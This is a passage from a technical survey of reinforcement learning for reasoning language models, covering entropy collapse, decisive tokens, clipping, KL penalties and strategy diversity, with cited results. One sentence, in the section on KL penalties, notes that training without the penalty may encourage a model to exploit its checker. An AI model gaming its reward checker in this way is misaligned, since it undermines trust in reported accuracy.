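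| Higher everywhere | 64 in a million | 0.67% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Higher at the decisions only | 64 in a million | 37% | 1 in 42,000 |

Raising the temperature at every token makes the model 64 times as likely to get all six decisions right, but about 55 times less likely to get all thousand routine tokens right. The chance of getting everything right is therefore only 1.16 times what it was. Raising the temperature only at the decisions would keep the full 64-fold gain.

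A real temperature change can do more harm than the example suggests. If every draw were between two tokens, raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would take a temperature of about 1.58, which would also lower a probability of 0.999 to 0.987. All thousand routine tokens would then be right about three times in a million. But the example assumes that every error ruins the answer. A model that checks its work can repair some errors, and many routine tokens have harmless synonyms.

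### Where the decisions sit in real answers

The idea that a few tokens determine the rest of a text predates most of this research. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that replacing one token with another likely one can greatly change the text that follows, though most such replacements change only the wording.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for such tokens by measuring entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions, so the model was almost certain what came next. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. The tokens with the highest entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were often word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

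The researchers then compared training on all tokens with training on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. Both versions used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for diverging from the reference model and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The table gives average accuracy per try over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Update on all tokens | Update on the top 20% by entropy |
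|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Updating only on the other 80% of tokens made accuracy much worse. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) retested the top-20% method with GRPO as the baseline and got mixed results. The method raised the 8-billion-parameter base model's average from 26.8% to 29.7%, made no difference for the 4-billion one, and changed the averages of two existing reasoning models by less than half a point. An update can therefore ignore most tokens with little loss of accuracy, but ignoring them doesn't reliably improve it.

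A second way to locate the decisions is to compare a model before and after training. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took answers written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the trained and base models' next-token probabilities at every position, given the same preceding text. The difference was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, and more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO.

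*Sparse but Critical* tested whether the few changed positions matter by mixing the two models. The base model generated the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever their distributions differed by more than a threshold. The paper also ran the experiment in reverse. The table shows the paper's figures for how many replacements it took on AIME 2024 to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

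| Trained model | Replacement | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens in base answers | 38 (3.9%) | from 8.2% to over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens in trained model's answers | 29 (5%) | from 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens in base answers | 280 (7.8%) | from 8.2% to over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens in trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | from 44.8% to under 8.5% |

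As the threshold falls, the mixture turns into the trained model, so it must eventually reach that model's accuracy. The result is informative because this takes so few replacements.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar test on four pairs of models, always taking the most likely token. The trained model's most likely token differed from the base model's at 1% to 4% of positions. Swapping in the trained model's token at all of these positions reproduced its accuracy exactly, but only because the resulting text is the trained model's own answer. Their control is better evidence that the choice of token matters, since inserting random alternatives from the base model's 20 most likely tokens did not raise accuracy above the base model's.

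On average, the base model ranked the token that training promoted about second. Ordinary sampling can easily pick the second-ranked token at any one position, but it rarely does so at every position where a solution needs it. If a solution needed the second-ranked token at ten positions, each with probability 0.3, about six rollouts in a million would pick all ten.

Real answers don't divide as neatly as the example, though. Training with DAPO also changed some tokens the base model was confident about. Many of the replacements that ruined an answer looked interchangeable with the original tokens to a human reader, so readers can't always tell which tokens are decisive.

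### Much of the variety is in the wording

Entropy shows where a model is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. A model evenly split between "so" and "thus" has the same token entropy as one evenly split between two methods of proof. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model split between "company" and "company's", which an entropy test counts as a fork. The paper instead proposes trying each candidate token, sampling several continuations, and checking whether the choice affects the later text. That test is more direct but requires far more sampling.

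Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how often high entropy marks a real choice of direction. To build a list of planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", they extracted phrases of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most tokens in these phrases were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase. The share of high-entropy tokens that mark real choices is probably higher, because a list of common phrases misses choices specific to one problem, such as a clever substitution.

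Uncertain tokens also cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) describes a method that restarts an answer from several branching points. In one example, the four tokens with the highest entropy all fell within one narrow stretch of the answer, so the restarts explored little outside it. Measuring entropy over whole sentences gave better branching points than measuring it token by token, even when the chosen tokens were forced apart.

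Whole answers show the same pattern. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted two correct solutions as different approaches only if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. People labelled 80 pairs of solutions by this definition. A language model judge agreed with their labels 85% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

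The judge then sorted correct solutions by approach, for problems where the researchers had confirmed at least three workable approaches. Sixteen correct solutions from the base model Qwen2.5-3B covered an average of 2.3 approaches per problem, and sixteen from the 7-billion-parameter version covered 2.0. After GRPO, both averages were about 1.8. Sampling seldom produced the other approaches, although a 4-billion-parameter model had solved the problems with them when told which to use. These averages include only problems that the models often solved, so they may not hold for harder ones.

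*Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) gives an example from AIME. The task is to find the sum of all positive integers $n$ for which $n+2$ divides $3(n+3)(n^2+9)$. Substituting $k = n+2$ reduces the condition to $k$ dividing 39, so $k$ is 3, 13 or 39, $n$ is 1, 11 or 37, and the sum is 49. A model trained with GRPO solved the problem in two of 16 rollouts, and both used this substitution and followed essentially the same steps.

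Automatic measures of variety can fail to distinguish new wording from a new approach. When Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, two common measures, one based on word overlap and one on numerical representations of meaning, gave the reworded pairs higher difference scores than pairs that used different approaches. Correct solutions to the same problem also share most of their text whatever the approach, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way.

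### Temperature as a search tool

Raising the temperature is the usual way to widen a search. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured how much answers to the same input differed in their four-word sequences and in their meaning, and both differences grew with temperature. But variety in wording was a poor guide to variety in meaning. Arithmetic sampling, which spreads parallel samples evenly over the model's distribution, scored highest on wording, at 0.882, and 0.299 on meaning. A method that selects for differences between candidates scored 0.857 on wording and 0.336 on meaning. The meaning scores probably overstate the variety of ideas, because they come from the kind of numerical representation that Lee and colleagues found unreliable.

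Raising the sampling temperature seems to help even less with finding different strategies. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used a language model to count distinct strategies among up to 32 correct answers to each AIME 2024 problem. A higher temperature added little variety for models trained with standard reinforcement learning methods.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why extra randomness often doesn't help. Token entropy describes one position at a time, but correctness depends on the whole text. Wrong texts also vastly outnumber right ones, so spreading probability evenly puts most of it on wrong answers.

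An entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards uncertainty at every token, has the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues added one to GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. Token entropy rose and answers grew longer, but average accuracy over six benchmarks was 34.5%, compared with 38.5% without the bonus.

The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature only where the model is uncertain. Wang, Yu and colleagues tried this at test time, using one temperature for the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain and another for the rest. Raising the temperature for the uncertain tokens gave much better AIME scores than raising it for the others, and the latter could turn the text into nonsense. This fits the example, in which extra randomness causes errors at the routine tokens.

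*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea during training. It tracked the entropy of recent tokens and used a higher temperature whenever the next token's entropy was in the upper part of that range. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% per try on AIME 2024, compared with 18.0% for DAPO at a fixed temperature of 1, and 11.5% compared with 9.9% on AIME 2025. With 256 tries, the two methods scored about the same on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the new method scored 40.5%, below both DAPO's 51.7% and the base model's 44.4%. Raising the temperature only at decisions should widen the set of problems the model can solve, but this method only made the model more reliable. One likely reason is that entropy is a poor guide to which tokens are decisions, so much of the extra randomness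 went into wording.

Measures other than entropy may be better at identifying which tokens to train on. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Entropy* that distributions with very different shapes can have the same entropy. They train only on the 10% of tokens whose distributions differ most from the average over the answer. On small Qwen2.5 models, this beat training on the 20% with the highest entropy by about 5% on pass@4, averaged over seven benchmarks.

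### One reward for every token

All the tokens in a GRPO rollout share one advantage, so the update has trouble reinforcing good decisions separately from bad ones. In the example, a rollout with five right decisions and one wrong one scores 0, and in any group that contains a success, the update penalises all six decisions equally. Getting the first decision right raises the chance of success tenfold, but only from 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 270,000, and a group of eight rollouts will almost never reveal the difference. Averaging over many rollouts separates good decisions from bad ones, since good ones appear more often in successful rollouts, but only if some rollouts succeed.

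It would be wrong to conclude that the thousand routine tokens drown out the six decisions. At temperature 1, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial z_{a_t}} = 1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A routine token with probability 0.999 contributes 0.001 to the update (one minus its probability), and a decision with probability 0.1 contributes 0.9. In a response with a thousand such routine tokens and six such decisions, the routine tokens contribute 1.0 in total and the decisions 5.4. High-probability tokens therefore barely affect the update, which helps explain why Wang, Yu and colleagues could ignore most of them with so little loss in performance. Uncertain tokens that change only the wording are a bigger problem, because their updates are as large as those of real decisions.

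Yeo and colleagues took right and wrong answers to 20 moderately difficult problems, cut each answer just before a 32-token stretch of high or low entropy, and had the model write 64 new continuations from that point. For Qwen3-8B-Base, restarting a wrong answer at a low-entropy stretch led to a correct result 3.2% of the time, compared with 15.9% at a high-entropy stretch. The model could therefore still succeed from the uncertain parts of wrong answers, but GRPO penalises those parts as heavily as the rest, which can eliminate these ways to succeed.

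The EAPO method keeps the average advantage of each rollout but distributes it unevenly across tokens. In successful rollouts, uncertain tokens get more of the credit, and in failed ones, confident tokens get more of the blame. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 31.0% for EAPO and 24.5% for GRPO, and pass@32 was 61.3% for EAPO and 50.4% for GRPO. The gain in pass@32 suggests that better credit assignment can widen the search even though the model still samples one token at a time.

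Wang, Xu and colleagues instead favoured planning phrases. They raised the advantage at those tokens by a fifth of its absolute value, which makes rewards larger and penalties smaller. Over six benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base but only 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Where sampling tokens is enough

Token sampling has the advantage that it can produce any answer, while a fixed menu could leave out the strategy a problem needs. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every possible text has some chance of appearing unless developers cut off the least likely tokens. Token sampling also requires no list of strategies, no judge to compare them and no second network to choose among them. The model already computes the probabilities that the update uses.

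Varying one token at a time works well when the right decisions are already fairly likely. If each of the six decisions in the example had a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.1, a rollout would succeed 4.3% of the time, and about 30% of groups of eight would contain a success. The R1-Zero run made large gains with plain token sampling, starting from a base model that already solved some AIME problems.

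When a base model already solves a problem some of the time, a small amount of ordinary sampling can produce enough variety to learn from. Akgül and colleagues drew 20 rollouts from a base model for each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the rollouts for 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers. They then made a single training pass over those 1,000 rollouts, strengthening or weakening only the high-entropy tokens and holding the rest close to the base model. Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, for about $5 of computing. Two published models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

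The method has to discard every problem that the base model never solves. Wang, Yu and colleagues hit this limit with Llama 3.1 8B, which solved about 1% of their training problems and soon began to repeat words. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from a larger model before running the reinforcement learning.

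## How training narrows what the model tries

The updates that make a model more accurate also change which answers it will try next. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, and found that token entropy drops sharply early in training unless the method includes a way to maintain it. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the full run, token entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy.

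### Why likely successes lower entropy

Entropy falls when an update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Take one position in a text, with raw scores $z_v$ and a temperature of 1. Differentiating the token entropy $H$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\pi(v)\,\big(\log \pi(v) + H\big)$$

The average of $\log \pi(v)$ under the policy is $-H$, so the bracket is positive for tokens with an above-average log-probability and negative for the rest. An update that changes the scores by small amounts $\Delta z_v$ therefore changes the entropy by

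$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi(v)\big(\log \pi(v) + H\big)\Delta z_v = -\operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

In the simplest model of training, each raw score is a separate parameter. A policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of token $v$ by an average of $\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability and $A(v)$ is its average advantage. The factor $\pi(v)$ appears because the model samples likely tokens more often, so they receive more updates. The central result of Cui and colleagues is that entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also have high advantages.

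Suppose a model chooses among three methods, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A correct method scores 1, the advantage is the reward minus its average, and the learning rate is 1. Entropy before the update is 0.802.

| Correct methods | Advantages of A, B, C | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | +0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.764, 0.154, 0.082 | 0.700 |
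| A and B | +0.1, +0.1, −0.9 | 0.718, 0.195, 0.087 | 0.770 |
| C only | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | 0.681, 0.205, 0.114 | 0.834 |

The formula predicts changes of −0.099, −0.032 and +0.032, close to the exact ones. When A and B are both correct, they have the same advantage, yet B becomes less likely. The model samples A more often, so training reinforces A more, which lowers the probability of B as well as C.

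Entropy can also rise, for example when only the model's rarest method works. But Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, which lowers entropy. This is expected of models that already lean towards right answers.

The formula is accurate when the change in raw scores is known. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured this change between neighbouring checkpoints of eleven training runs, and the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. Estimating the effect on single tokens during training is harder. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that Cui and colleagues' estimate of this effect correlated with the real change at 0.05 at most, while their own estimate, which accounts for the entropy at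 each position, reached about 0.4.

### How accuracy trades against entropy

Cui and colleagues also fitted an equation to the relation between accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, and token entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data but hardly on the algorithm. Cui and colleagues fitted them to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1%.

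When entropy reaches zero, $e^H$ is 1 and accuracy is at its ceiling, $b - a$. Suppose a run starts with entropy of 0.6. Once entropy has fallen by 73%, to 0.16, accuracy has risen by $a(e^{0.6} - e^{0.16}) \approx 0.65a$, out of a possible $a(e^{0.6} - 1) \approx 0.82a$. The run has made 79% of its possible gain, and further training can add at most the remaining 21%.

The equation describes runs that don't control entropy, and it doesn't show that entropy must fall for accuracy to rise. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while holding entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in an ordinary run, where it levelled off soon after entropy collapsed. The ceiling therefore depends on the training method as well as the model.

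### Successes do most of the narrowing

According to Hao and colleagues, rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one concentrates probability on the tokens the model already favours. Rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one shifts probability towards the alternatives.

Most tokens a model samples are already likely, so rewarding them mostly narrows the policy and penalizing them mostly widens it. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on right answers but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

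In GRPO the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the two effects might seem to cancel. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, explain why they do not. Their analysis also drops the assumption that each raw score is a separate parameter. In a real network all the scores depend on shared parameters, so strengthening one token also moves others. Li and colleagues therefore work with the changes in probability, $\delta p_i$, whatever caused them. These changes sum to zero, and for small steps

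$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i \delta p_i \log p_i$$

If an update raises the probability of token $k$, entropy falls whenever

$$p_k > \prod_{i \neq k} p_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\frac{\delta p_i}{\delta p_k}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of token $k$'s probability gain that comes from token $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Entropy falls if token $k$ was already more likely than the weighted geometric average of the probabilities of the tokens it gains from. For example, entropy falls when a token at 0.7 gains from tokens at 0.2 and 0.1, but not when a token at 0.1 gains from one at 0.7.

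In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, sampled answers were on average well above the threshold, and the model was consistently more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Confidence magnifies the effect on entropy, so rewarding right answers lowers entropy more than penalizing wrong answers raises it. The theorem leaves out clipping and holds only for small steps.

Li and colleagues use the sign of the advantage to control entropy directly. When entropy drops below a target range, their method updates only on rollouts with negative advantages, and when entropy rises above the range, it updates only on those with positive advantages. With the best schedule, which lowered the target slowly and linearly, pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than the baseline's. But when entropy is below the range, the method discards every success, including rare ones on hard problems.

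### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds an entropy term, $\alpha H$, to the training objective. By the first formula above, this term changes each token's raw score in proportion to $-\alpha\,\pi(v)(\log\pi(v) + H)$, which lowers the scores of likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones at every position.

The strength of the entropy bonus, $\alpha$, is hard to set because a small value has no effect and a large one makes entropy climb rapidly. Cui and colleagues found the standard bonus ineffective. Jin and colleagues used a version meant to hold entropy steady, which raises $\alpha$ while entropy is below its starting value and turns the bonus off when entropy is above that value.

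Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, argue that long answers make the problem worse. The entropy gradient contains the factor $1 + \log\pi(v)$, whose size grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Nearly all of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary are in this position, since on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. For any threshold $\delta$ and vocabulary size $V$, the factors of the tokens below the threshold add up to at least

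$$\left(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\right)\left|1 + \log\delta\right|$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$, that is more than a million at each position, and the bonus applies at every position of an answer that can be thousands of tokens long.

This sum overstates the pressure on the network because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out how the probabilities depend on the parameters. The effect on a raw score contains another factor of $\pi(v)$, which is tiny for these tokens. If 150,000 unlikely tokens shared a total probability of 0.0001, the effects on their raw scores would add up to only about $0.002\alpha$. Better evidence is that in practice, with a coefficient of 0.05, the bonus drove the policy towards choosing tokens uniformly at random. An odd token also does more harm early in a derivation of 8,000 tokens than in a short reply, because everything after it builds on it.

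Info-GRPO adds a line with a randomly drawn seed, such as a number from 1 to 10, to the prompt for half of the rollouts on each problem. The training objective favours low entropy given the seed and moderately high entropy without one, so the model should produce different answers for different seeds, each with confidence. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 49.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

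Other methods give larger advantages to tokens the model is uncertain about. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy had begun to fall, two of these methods made it fall faster than plain GRPO did. Updates at uncertain tokens change entropy most, so enlarging them speeds up any rise or fall already under way.

### A looser upper clip

GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. It stops strengthening a token once this ratio rises above $1 + \varepsilon$ and stops weakening it once the ratio falls below $1 - \varepsilon$, usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that the upper limit constrains only unlikely tokens. A token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

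DAPO raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, since loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. If a token's probability rose by the maximum allowed in every round of rollouts, it would take 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old limit and 16 with the new one. In *DAPO*'s tests, which added one technique at a time, this change raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 36% to 38%, a small part of the full method's rise from 30% to 50%.

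Clipping's effect on entropy is well established. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper clipping limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they loosened each limit to 0.28.

Loosening the limit gives little control over the final level of entropy. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, it made entropy rise during training, and more updates per batch made entropy rise faster. It also mainly affects unlikely tokens in right answers, so it does nothing directly about the likely tokens that cause most of the fall in entropy.

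### Holding back the tokens with the highest covariance

A small fraction of tokens contributes a very large share of the covariance, so Cui and colleagues restrict the updates only on those tokens. Their first method, Clip-Cov, removes a few high-covariance tokens from the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, used it on 0.02% of tokens. Their second method, KL-Cov, keeps the tokens in the update but adds a penalty. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), this penalty applies to the tokens with the highest covariance and grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the rollouts.

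With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than where it levelled off with GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy Cui and colleagues report across seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Looser upper clip | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Other teams have had mixed results with the covariance methods. When Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with each method, both averaged 39.3% over five benchmarks, below GRPO's 41.2%. In *What Broke & Why*, Clip-Cov worked where earlier attempts had failed, and entropy fell gradually from about 0.73 to 0.64 over a long run with an agent model.

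The worst failure occurred in a 7-billion-parameter run by Yu and colleagues. With Clip-Cov, the model solved 60.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 3,600 steps (the paper's results table gives 72.8%). By step 4,000 it solved 0.2%, and it never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every rollout failed, most groups had no advantages to learn from, and in most updates Clip-Cov had no tokens to hold back. The run shows that Clip-Cov doesn't prevent such a breakdown, but a single run isn't enough to conclude that Clip-Cov causes one.

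### A penalty for leaving the base model

GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the base model, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty contains an entropy bonus:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The second term favours answers that the base model finds likely. With reward $R(y)$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

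$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Every answer that the base model can write keeps a probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and argue that it can favour collapse. They compare two answers under the best policy:

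$$\log\frac{\pi^\star(y_1)}{\pi^\star(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With a verifiable reward, two correct answers have the same $R$, so the last term is zero and the best policy keeps the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the base model writes one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the best policy. In the earlier example with A and B both correct, the best policy keeps their ratio at 3.5 to 1, while one step without the penalty raised it to 3.7. The penalty can therefore stop training from widening the base model's gap between correct answers, but it can't close that gap.

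A weak penalty concentrates the policy far more when rewards are unequal. If two answers are equally likely in the base model, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the best policy makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. By the theorem, the worse answer still has a probability above zero, but that probability is too small for the answer to be sampled in practice.

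GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward for good answers. Their method, MARA, picks the good answer $z$ in the batch that the base model finds likeliest and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers become equally likely. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. But any text that is unlikely under the base model gets the extra reward, even if only its wording is unusual and not its method.

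*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage common outcomes get from appearing more often.

Many recent methods, including DAPO, drop the KL penalty because a reasoning model has to move far from its base. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, warn that this can destabilise training and encourage the model to exploit the checker. Measuring the divergence from the base model to the policy instead doesn't solve the problem, because it puts probability on irrelevant text. *SAGE* keeps the penalty but changes its target, so that the policy stays close to a version of the base model with more weight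 on underexplored answers. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best variant uses entropy to decide where to add weight, although entropy also rises where a model merely restates the problem.

### What entropy fails to measure

All these methods treat entropy as a sign of exploration. To test that assumption, Yu and colleagues used six methods to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, 27.8%, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and averaged 23.4%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov had the highest average accuracy. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since each method was run only once and some of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems.

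Their explanation for the mismatch is that average token entropy mixes right and wrong answers:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p_+ H_{\text{tok},+} + p_- H_{\text{tok},-}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of right and wrong answers, and the other terms are the token entropies within each group. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all twelve models compared. If entropy is 0.6 in wrong answers and 0.4 in right ones, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers average entropy from 0.54 to 0.46, even though the entropy within each group is unchanged.

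Yu and colleagues also used a judge model to sort correct solutions by strategy. All six methods reduced the effective number of strategies, by 0.1% to 16.3% at the smaller model size. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, though the comparison includes only five or six methods per size. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. At the smaller size, it still solved 61.0% of MATH500 problems on the first try, close to GRPO's 63.8%, but its pass@64 was 85.6%, against 93.0% for GRPO and 92.8% for the base model. GTPO also lost the most strategies at both sizes. So a moderate fall in entropy is a poor guide to exploration, but a fall to near zero can still be a warning sign.

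The relation between entropy and accuracy also varies between tasks. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlations between the two during training on mathematics ranged from +0.63 for instruction following to −0.89 for programming, and most of those for mathematics were weak.

Fu and colleagues propose to measure only the spread among correct answers. With $r(y)$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they define effective entropy as

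$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Adding this bonus to the GRPO objective reinforces correct answers, especially unlikely ones, and wrong answers get no bonus. It improved average accuracy over GRPO for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On problems that both methods solved, it also produced more distinct strategies than GRPO among the same number of correct answers. Pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

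Effective entropy rises with accuracy as well as variety, as Fu and colleagues note. If a model spreads a 30% chance of success evenly over 1,000 correct texts, its effective entropy is 2.4. Doubling that chance to 60% over the same texts raises effective entropy to 4.5, even though the model has no new correct answers. Effective entropy also counts two wordings of one proof as different answers.

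### Whether the lost variety is in the wording

A model can lose entropy without losing ideas, for example by settling on one way of naming its variables. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether RLVR removes only this kind of variety. The researchers collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 AIME problems from a range of leading models, had a language model split them into steps, and merged steps with the same meaning. This produced a tree for each problem, in which the branches at each point differ in content.

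At a branching point, the researchers gave a model two continuations and computed the average log-probability per token of each. They converted the two averages into probabilities that sum to 1 and computed the entropy. For example, averages of −0.5 and −1.5 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58, compared with 0.69 if the model has no preference. Some pairs differed only in wording and others in meaning, so the researchers could compare the model's preferences between wordings with its preferences between meanings.

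Models trained with RLVR had stronger preferences between continuations than models trained only on worked solutions, even when the continuations differed in meaning. Other models had written these continuations, so they might not have reflected what the trained models would write themselves. But when the researchers sampled new continuations from the trained models, the RLVR models produced fewer distinct ideas from the same number of samples.

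The same training made the models better at carrying out what they tried. In mazes they broke the rules less often and backtracked better, and in mathematics they recovered better from distracting steps. Saha and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy per try comes from more valid reasoning and the loss of variety from the stronger preferences.

### Narrowing at the opening

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used the number game Countdown because a program can list every correct equation. They studied two training runs, a PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B and a public GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of that model.

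| Run and checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Correct equations found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, training widened the search at first because the base model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. After step 50, the model solved more problems per try but found fewer different equations, even on problems it could solve throughout training.

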